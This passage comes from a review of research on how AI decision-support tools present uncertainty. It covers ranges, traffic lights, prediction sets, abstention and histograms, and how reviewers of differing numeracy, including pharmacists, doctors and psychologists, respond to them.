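These results need repeating. The researchers compared three displays with the baseline on about ten measures, and several of the main differences passed only the usual 5% threshold, so some could be due to chance. They also calculated uncertainty differently at each level of detail, so the study can't separate the effect of showing more detail from the effect of showing a different number.

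Giving a separate percentage for each claim also creates a new arithmetic problem. If an answer depends on five claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A reader who sees "90%" five times could easily think the answer is 90% reliable. Numeracy might matter more here than with a single percentage, but the study has no results on this. The researchers also recruited people with degrees and some familiarity with data analysis, which probably left out many of the people who would struggle most.

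### Ranges, and two reasons for doubt

An AI can be uncertain because it has seen few similar cases (*epistemic* uncertainty) or because similar cases turn out differently (*aleatoric* uncertainty). Collecting more examples reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

"Confidence 72%" could describe either kind of uncertainty, but the two can call for different actions from a reviewer. An AI trained on few moles on dark skin may be unsure about one that an experienced dermatologist would find easy to judge. But if a photograph doesn't show whether a mole is cancerous, looking at the photograph again won't help, and the patient may need a biopsy.

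Holstein and colleagues ran two experiments on house prices, each with 80 people, to test whether the stated source of an AI's uncertainty changes how people respond to it. In the first, participants estimated the price of 12 houses, saw a range such as "$97,000 to $103,000" from a simulated AI, and revised their estimates. Half read that the uncertainty came from variation in the data, and half that it came from gaps in the AI's knowledge.

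The ranges extended by between 3% and 90% on either side of the AI's estimate. The researchers set the estimate further from the true price when the range was wider, so the width was a good guide to how wrong the AI might be.

People whose first estimate fell outside the AI's range relied less on its advice when the range was wider, as they should have. When the uncertainty came from variation in the data, the published model gives a weight of advice of about 0.84 for a range of ±10% and 0.57 for ±90%. The drop was steeper when the uncertainty came from gaps in the AI's knowledge, with a weight of 0.42 at ±90%, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

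People whose first guess was already inside the range moved only about a quarter to a third of the way to the midpoint, however wide the range was. This is a problem because wider ranges include more first guesses, so an AI with less information can appear to agree with people more often. Someone who guesses $150,000 has a reason to reconsider after seeing "$97,000 to $103,000", but "$10,000 to $190,000" seems to confirm the guess.

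In the second experiment, participants estimated 16 prices. One group saw only a range, and the other also saw a rating of each source of uncertainty from "very low" to "very high". The average weight of advice was similar in both groups (0.48 and 0.45, p = 0.32). In the group with ratings, the average weight fell from 0.88 when both sources were rated very low to 0.18 when both were rated very high. Participants responded about equally to the two sources at every level.

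With 40 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. It also measured only how far people moved towards the AI's estimate. The main reason to separate the sources of uncertainty is to help reviewers choose what to do next, such as asking a specialist or ordering another test, but participants had no such choice.

Holstein and colleagues do not report results by numeracy. They also excluded people who failed a comprehension check twice, and these people may be the most likely to misread a range at work. In the weather experiments, numeracy only partly explained such misreadings.

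### Colours, lists and full distributions

Replacing numbers with pictures can change decisions by hiding differences between the numbers. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, asked 104 people to answer customers' emails by choosing from eight prepared replies. An AI ranked the replies and showed either a decimal such as 0.57 or a traffic light beside each. For two of the ten emails, the AI ranked a wrong reply first and the right one second.

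| First reply (wrong) | Second reply (right) | Correct with decimals | Correct with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57, yellow | 0.43, yellow | 66% | 88% |
| 0.50, yellow | 0.24, red | 96% | 80% or 84% |

(The paper is inconsistent about which of two emails the second row describes.)

When both replies had a yellow traffic light, people had to choose for themselves, and most chose correctly. The decimals ranked one reply above the other, which gave people a ranking to follow. When the correct reply had a red light, the colour put some people off choosing it. Whether the traffic lights helped therefore seems to have depended on where the designers set the boundary between yellow and red. The lights did not detectably reduce mental workload.

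This explanation covers two emails, and neither difference would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of emails compared. Markus and colleagues don't report results by numeracy, so it's unclear whether the people misled by "0.57" were less numerate.

Two yellow lights work much like a *prediction set*, which is a list of the answers an AI can't rule out. One common way to build one is:

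1. Collect past cases with known answers, and note the probability the AI gave to each right answer.
2. Find the cut-off that 90% of those probabilities reach. Suppose it is 10%.
3. For a new case, list every answer with a probability of at least 10%.

If the AI gives five diagnoses probabilities of 72%, 15%, 8%, 3% and 2%, the reviewer sees a list of only the first two. Over many similar cases, about 90% of the lists will include the right answer, but some kinds of list can include it more often than others. For example, if half the lists have one answer and are right 97% of the time, and the other half are longer and include the right answer 83% of the time, the overall rate is still 90%.

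A reader therefore has to understand that a longer list means more doubt, and that the 90% describes the method rather than the particular list. A list may stop people from automatically accepting the answer the AI rates most likely. But it hides the difference between 72% and 15%, and an answer missing from the list can look impossible, as the red reply may have done.

A full distribution keeps that information by showing a probability for every answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared this format with other kinds of help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. In the study, 100 people worked on visual puzzles and 80 on verbal logic questions, with 20 people assigned to each display.

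| Display | Correct, visual puzzles | Correct, verbal logic |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6% | not tested |
| AI's answer only | between 53.5% and 60.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 60.5% | 47.0% |
| Answer and AI-written explanation | between 53.5% and 60.5% | 72.5% |

On the visual puzzles, the differences between the AI displays could easily be due to chance. On the verbal questions, people did much better with an explanation than with probabilities, and they beat the AI's own 60% only with the explanation.

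People didn't use all the information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues later applied a simple rule to the visual puzzles, accepting the AI's answer if its two highest probabilities were far enough apart and otherwise keeping the person's answer. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%, although a rule devised afterwards may do less well on new puzzles. More numerate people might be better at comparing the top two probabilities, but the main results don't divide people by numeracy, and 20 people per display would be too few to tell whether they are.

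### Abstention

When an AI abstains, the reviewer has no number to interpret. If the invented calibrated system withheld its 100 answers at 60% confidence, it would be right on 81% of the rest, up from 74% overall. But the reviewer would have to handle the withheld cases without help, and those are probably harder than average.

Abstaining can also change how people treat the advice they still receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. About half the participants got advice every time. The others read that the AI would advise only when its input was highly valuable, and saw "No advice available" on two decisions. None of the participants learned whether their choices were right.

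Both groups received good advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it.

| Self-rated financial expertise | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| High (115 people) | 38% | 53% |
| Lower (340 people) | 73% | 68% |
| Everyone | 64% | 64% |

Abstention affected people who considered themselves experts differently from everyone else (p = 0.016), although the last row, calculated from the published figures, seems to show no effect. The self-rated experts accepted more advice, and the others seem to have accepted slightly less, although that drop wasn't significant on its own. With abstention, final accuracy was higher for self-rated experts (87% against 78%) and lower for everyone else (85% against 90%).

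The difference didn't appear when Wolczynski and colleagues measured skill by people's accuracy on earlier decisions instead of self-rated expertise. Self-rated expertise resembles subjective numeracy more than tested numeracy, so the difference doesn't show that abstention suits numerate people. The researchers also measured need for cognition with three questions, but they don't report whether it changed the effect of abstention.

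The researchers think abstention spared self-rated experts the effort of constantly weighing the AI's opinion against their own. These experts found the AI less mentally demanding when it sometimes abstained (2.1 against 2.6 out of 5), and others didn't. But in the researchers' analysis, the lower mental demand accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points by which experts' acceptance rose.

Another possible cause is that the AI often contradicted people. The AI that always gave advice disagreed with them about three times in the first six decisions, while the one that could abstain disagreed only about once. The researchers found no sign that this mattered, but the group that always got advice included only 55 self-rated experts, so the test was weak.

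The AI always gave correct advice when it answered, and it abstained at random. The experiment therefore couldn't test the main purpose of abstention, which is to remove bad advice. If abstention makes confident reviewers more willing to accept the remaining advice, they may also accept more of the errors that abstention doesn't remove.

### How numeracy might change these results

None of these seven studies breaks down its main results by participants' tested numeracy. For each format, either more numerate or less numerate people could plausibly benefit more, and an experiment could show which.

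| Format | Less numerate people may gain more because | More numerate people may gain more because | Comparison that would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal hedge | It needs no arithmetic | They may translate words into likelihoods more consistently | Word, number or both on the same cases |
| Marked words | Colour shows them where to look | They may realise that an unmarked word can be wrong | Marks or none, with errors in marked and unmarked words |
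| Percentage for each claim | It shows which claim to check | They can combine several percentages | Separate percentages or one correct overall figure |
| Range | Its width is visible without calculation | They can estimate the chance of crossing a limit | Range alone or with that chance stated |
| List of answers | There are no probabilities to compare | They may understand what the 90% refers to | List or full distribution, including lists that omit the right answer |
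| Abstention | The AI applies the cut-off for them | They may cope better with the withheld cases | Abstention or a percentage, counting decisions on withheld cases too |

For each comparison, researchers should test whether numeracy changes the effect on how often reviewers decide correctly, then repeat the test with an overconfident system. When the stated number is wrong, numerate people may make more mistakes than others because they follow it more closely, or fewer because they notice sooner that it doesn't match the outcomes. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to give some participants feedback on outcomes.

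Such experiments could use fewer participants by adapting a recruitment method from the abstention study, in which Wolczynski and colleagues deliberately recruited extra people who were likely to have very high or very low financial expertise. A numeracy study could recruit only from the top and bottom quarters of test scores. If scores are normally distributed and numeracy has a steady effect across the scale, the study would need about 210 people per display, instead of about 385, to distinguish a correlation of 0.2 with one display from no correlation with the other. However, it would provide no data on the middle half of the reviewer pool.

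## Tests, surveys and case studies of professionals

Most participants in the experiments so far were students, online workers or other volunteers with no training in the task. People who check AI output at work often have years of training and may be better with numbers than the public. But they could differ a lot from one another, and a format for stating uncertainty that works for most pharmacists or doctors could still not work for others.

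### How numeracy is spread

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, tests adults' skills about once a decade. In the latest round, people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies solved practical maths problems, scored from 0 to 500. The average was 263, with a standard deviation of 58. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* divides the scores into six levels.

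| Level | Score | Share of adults | What people at this level can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Under 176 | 8.6% | Solve one-step problems with whole numbers |
| 1 | 176–225 | 16.3% | Use common fractions and percentages if there is little other information |
| 2 | 226–275 | 30.6% | Carry out several steps and read slightly complex charts |
| 3 | 276–325 | 30.6% | Work out how to use figures when the problem doesn't make it obvious |
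| 4 | 326–375 | 12.2% | Devise a strategy for an unfamiliar problem with several steps |
| 5 | 376 or more | 1.7% | Judge whether data support a claim |

The survey's level descriptions give a rough idea of who could use an AI display, though the survey didn't include any. Someone at Level 1 can probably read "72%" on an uncluttered screen. Working out the chance of cancer from a detection rate and a false-alarm rate probably takes at least Level 3, which more than half of adults don't reach.

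The share of adults at Level 1 or below is 10% in Japan and 56% in Chile. In the United States, the average score is 249, and the gap between the top and bottom tenths is more than 160 points, one of the widest in the survey. Numeracy may therefore vary more among a company's reviewers in several countries than any single-country experiment would suggest.

People with jobs can still have low numeracy. According to the OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, seven in ten adults with low skills are in the labour market, compared with eight in ten of those with intermediate skills. "Low skills" here means Level 1 or below in literacy or numeracy, and 31% of adults are in this group. Since 25% of adults have low numeracy, about 6% must have low literacy but not low numeracy. A long verbal explanation of an AI's confidence could confuse these people more than a percentage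 would.

Numeracy tends to rise with education, but it still varies among graduates. Those with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) average 304 points, and other graduates average 285. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 50 (an assumption, slightly below the figure for all adults), about 29% of STEM graduates and 43% of the others would score below Level 3.

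### What professional training changes

On the Berlin test, a far smaller share of graduating physician assistants than of online workers scored in the lowest quarter, but the share in the highest quarter was only slightly larger. Professional training therefore seems to go with fewer very low scores, though not everyone who has it is highly numerate. Selection rather than training may explain the scarcity of low scores, because colleges turn away many applicants with weak maths.

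Medical students got more than half of their diagnostic problems wrong even when the numbers were given as natural frequencies, so a hospital can't assume that all its doctors will interpret a detection rate correctly.

### Pharmacists who saw an AI's doubts

Pharmacists already do something very like AI review when they check that a bottle filled by a machine or a colleague contains the right pills. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues had 30 US pharmacists check 200 bottles on a screen, 100 with an AI's help and 100 without.

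The AI's advice appeared as four checkboxes, for the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line. The advice was to accept the pill if all four boxes were green and to reject it otherwise. All the pharmacists saw the boxes, and half also saw a histogram of the AI's uncertainty. To make it, the researchers ran the AI 50 times on each photograph, each time with random parts of the network switched off, and plotted the 50 probabilities it gave for its identification of the pill. The more these probabilities varied, the wider the histogram was.

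The table shows how often pharmacists made the correct decision. The figures without AI come from a different set of bottles, so they vary only by whether the bottle held the right pills.

| AI's advice | Bottles per person | No AI | Boxes only | Boxes and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, right pills | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Reject, wrong pills | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Reject, right pills | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
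| Accept, wrong pills | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All bottles | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

The pharmacists did better with the AI than without it, and much better than the 82% they would have scored by copying it. In several earlier experiments, laypeople did no better than they would have by copying the AI. The pharmacists had two advantages, since they could check the AI's answer by comparing two pictures and they learned after every decision whether it was right. The researchers had also deliberately made the AI less accurate. It normally identifies 98% of pills correctly, and people may find it much harder to improve on a system that good.

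When the AI accepted the wrong pills, its most dangerous mistake, pharmacists who saw the histogram caught 25 of 30 errors and the others caught 23 of 30. Each person saw only two such bottles. Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists from these errors, but a difference of two decisions is no evidence that it did.

The evidence that the histogram did harm is stronger. Pharmacists who saw it wrongly rejected about 53 of 900 bottles that the AI had correctly accepted, compared with about 7 of 900 for the others. Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram made people doubtful and therefore cautious. This can't be the whole explanation, because when the AI wrongly rejected a bottle, the same pharmacists were less likely to reject it than those who saw only the boxes.

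Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, give another reason to question it. They analysed the same experiment and report that whenever the AI correctly accepted a bottle, the histogram was a solid green bar, meaning the AI was sure, so it gave pharmacists no reason to hesitate. Histograms that showed uncertainty about other bottles may have made them wary in general, or the two groups may have been different. The group with the histogram was about seven years younger on average, and with 15 people in each group, random assignment can easily leave such gaps.

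Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how common errors are. In the experiment, 24% of bottles held the wrong pills. Suppose instead that a pharmacy misfills 15 bottles in 1,000, the AI's advice is right on all of them, and pharmacists behave as they did in the study. With the histogram, they would needlessly reject about 50 more bottles and catch 0.6 more misfilled ones. That is worthwhile only if giving a patient the wrong drug is at least about 80 times as bad as a needless rejection. It may well be, but an organisation should work this out for its own error rate before choosing a display.

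### Trust fell when decisions improved

Kim and colleagues asked the pharmacists to rate their trust in the AI after every bottle. By the end, those with the histogram trusted the AI more than those without it (p = 0.04 on a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.07). Average trust over the whole session was 77 out of 100 with the histogram and 70 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

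Trust changed from one bottle to the next. When the AI correctly rejected a bottle, trust tended to rise among pharmacists who saw only the boxes and fall among those who also saw the histogram. In 16 of these 22 cases the histogram was wide and multicoloured, which seems to have made the AI look unreliable even though its advice was right. Yet the pharmacists with the histogram made better decisions on these bottles (96.1% correct against 91.8%). Someone who measured only trust might have concluded that the histogram did harm here.

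Neither paper reports a numeracy test, though one pharmacist thought the histogram would be too much for people less comfortable with statistics. Without test results, the 53 needless rejections are harder to interpret. Each pharmacist could have made three or four, or a few who misread the histogram could have made nearly all of them. An employer might change the display in the first case and train those few people in the second.

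The sessions lasted about an hour, so a short numeracy test would have been easy to add. But with 15 people per display, the study could reliably have detected a correlation between numeracy and performance only if it was about 0.67 or higher, and earlier research suggests a much weaker one.

### How much uncertainty to show

An AI could also give clinicians more detail about its uncertainty than they can use. In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) gave 101 health professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic recommendations from an AI, with either no information about its uncertainty, a moderate amount or a high amount.

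Both moderate and high levels of information gave people a more accurate idea of what the AI could do and improved their mental workload. The high level didn't make the AI seem more transparent. Jaki and colleagues conclude that moderate information best supports appropriate reliance, where people follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

The study measured reliance as well as impressions, so it is more relevant to reviewers than a survey of trust. The researchers' explanation is less certain. They found that changes in workload and in people's understanding of the AI statistically accounted for effects on reliance. But they assigned the level of information each person received, not how well each person understood the AI, so something else about the people who understood it better could have improved their reliance. Numeracy is an obvious candidate, and it wasn't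 one of the three mechanisms they tested.

The case for "moderate" over "high" also needs a larger study. If the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 34 people, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

### Screeners who mixed up the words but read the picture

*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) gives a closer look at how professionals interpret uncertainty, through interviews with five psychologists at an online clinic in Denmark. All five were on the nine-person team that decides which applicants to invite for an interview. Each tried an AI that uses questionnaire answers to predict whether a patient needs treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia.

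The AI ran 100 times per patient, and the screen showed the probabilities as violin plots, shapes that are thickest where the results cluster. The researchers defined "confidence" as the probability of the prediction and "uncertainty" as the width of the shape. The psychologists kept confusing the two terms but could mostly explain the plots in their own words. One said that if the shapes for two treatments overlapped too much, the team should review the case. Another looked for the thickest part to find the probability but wasn't sure whether one shape counted as wide.

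That last comment reflects a weakness of such displays. A reader has to interpret both a probability and how much it varies, and it isn't obvious how to use the variation. Suppose one patient gets 72% on every run, while another gets 50% on half the runs and 94% on the rest. Both average 72%. If that average is well calibrated for each kind of case, accepting either answer is equally likely to be a mistake, and the spread shouldn't change the decision. The spread is useful if cases with a wide spread turn out to be wrong more often than the average suggests, or if it indicates that more information would help. A display should explain which of these applies.

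The AI also helped the psychologists notice details they had missed. One fictional patient had low scores on every questionnaire but had ticked a box saying he had a phobia. Several psychologists overlooked the tick until the AI predicted a specific phobia and they looked for the reason.

The professionals said they would let the AI send clear cases to an interview but not turn anyone away. This resembles the rule that accepting an answer requires more confidence when an error could do more harm. A needless interview wastes an hour, while a wrong rejection could leave a sick person without treatment. They also wanted the AI to consider what patients wrote in their own words, which it couldn't do.

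Kelly and colleagues interviewed psychologists about trust, using four invented patients. The answers show what the psychologists thought they would do, but not how accurately they would do it. One psychologist noticed that a bar chart could mislead because the questionnaires had different maximum scores, which suggests that some of the team read figures more critically than others. Kelly and colleagues didn't test numeracy, and with only five people they couldn't have told whether it was the reason.

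### Doctors who didn't learn from their patients

The US national security professionals who forecast events gave an algorithm's advice little weight, but doctors in two recent experiments kept following an AI after their own cases in the study had shown it to be wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited the doctors online and gave them 60 invented patients with an invented disease.

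An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were unrelated to recovery. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered. In the second, the drug was useless, and 70% recovered with or without it.

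Afterwards the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| Experiment | "High" patients treated | "Low" patients treated | Rating for "high" | Rating for "low" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works (105 doctors) | 89% | 56% | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| Drug is useless (118 doctors) | 78% | 37% | 68 | 47 | 0 |

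The false labels caused harm in the first experiment. Doctors left about 13 of the 30 patients labelled "low" untreated, and on average 6 or 7 of these needed the drug to recover.

Following the labels also made them look true. Because doctors treated more of the "high" patients, about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the "low" group. A doctor had to compare recovery rates among only the treated patients to see that the labels were wrong. Roughly 19 of 27 treated patients recovered in the "high" group and 12 of 17 in the "low" group, or about 70% in both. Anyone who compared 19 with 12 would have thought the AI was right. Dutch newspaper readers could also make the mistake of comparing counts instead of rates in the fictional drug trial.

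More numerate doctors might therefore have been better at spotting the false labels, but Vinas and colleagues didn't test numeracy. They measured attitudes to AI and how reliable this AI seemed in the first experiment. Neither had a detectable effect on how closely doctors followed the labels when deciding whom to treat.

In an earlier study, the same researchers found this pattern among ordinary internet users, so a medical qualification doesn't seem to prevent it. But they didn't compare doctors and laypeople directly, and doctors may make the error less often or less severely. The doctors also lacked most of the information they usually have, such as a patient's history. It was reasonable for them to follow the labels at first, since the disease was unfamiliar and they had no information about the AI's accuracy, but less reasonable to rate a useless drug at 68 after seeing 60 outcomes.

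The AI stated no uncertainty, so the experiments can't show whether reading "low sensitivity, confidence 60%" would have encouraged doctors to test the labels. But they do show that feedback isn't always enough to correct a bad AI. The pharmacists learned directly whether each bottle held the right pills, while the doctors saw only whether a patient recovered and had to work out what that implied about the AI. Many reviewers will get indirect feedback, as the doctors did.

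### Patients who hear two opinions

A clinician who overrules an AI may have to explain the decision to a patient. In September 2022, Reading Turchioe, Desai and colleagues asked 500 American adults how they would react if a computer program disagreed with their mental health professional (*Differing perspectives on artificial intelligence in mental healthcare among patients*, 2024). The participants were a general online sample, and 43% had a history of mental illness. They also rated their own numeracy.

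| Response to the disagreement | Lower self-rated numeracy (283 people) | Higher self-rated numeracy (216 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Would question the professional's assessment | 57% | 47% |
| Would trust the professional as before | 13% | 22% |

The rest were unsure. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers ran many such comparisons, so it may not hold up in another sample.

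People with lower self-rated numeracy were more likely than those with higher self-rated numeracy to be "very uncomfortable" with an AI telling them they were depressed (42% against 34%), so they were not keener on AI in every respect. But about 30% of each group were at least somewhat comfortable with it, so the groups differed more in how strongly they objected than in how many accepted it.

These are attitudes to an imagined situation. They don't show whether patients would follow the AI or how clinicians with different levels of numeracy use it. They do suggest that some patients would want a reason when a clinician overrules the AI, and a clinician who can't explain what "72%" means may have trouble giving one.

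### AI tools in everyday use

Experiments can't fully reproduce a busy ward. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians and other health workers using AI, some of them in real workplaces. In one workplace study, an AI linked to patients' electronic records alerted staff to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The evaluators tracked how often staff acted on an alert, whether they completed the screening and started the treatment protocol, and how many patients died, adjusted for risk.

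Such measures come closer to patients' interests than a trust rating does, but a hospital-wide ratio of actions to alerts combines everyone's decisions. If staff act on 60% of alerts, most of them may each act on about 60%, or some may act on nearly every alert while others ignore most of them. Even separate figures for each person wouldn't show whether numeracy explains the difference unless the hospital had also tested their numeracy.

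Some workers review AI output as their main task. Strong and colleagues describe long-term fieldwork with specialists who check the billing codes that software assigns to medical records. The specialists treated the software's codes as a rough draft, corrected them and took full responsibility for the result. The review found 11 studies of administrative and documentation work like this, compared with 88 of diagnosis. In all 11, a person had to review and approve what the AI produced, but only four measured the quality of the output against a correct answer or an agreed score.

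The review also counted 53 studies in which explanations or stated uncertainty featured prominently. In 38 of them, these made the AI easier to interpret or diagnoses more accurate. In 22, the format mattered, and some versions added to people's mental workload or led them to rely on the AI too much. Some studies found both, so the same kind of display can have both benefits and harms.

Of the 140 studies, 57 explicitly measured trust, and 41 of those relied mainly on self-reports. This is risky, because the pharmacists' trust fell on the bottles where the histogram seems to have improved their decisions. A hospital that wants to know whether its display works for less numerate staff would need to record each person's numeracy score, what they did with each AI answer, and whether that answer later proved right.
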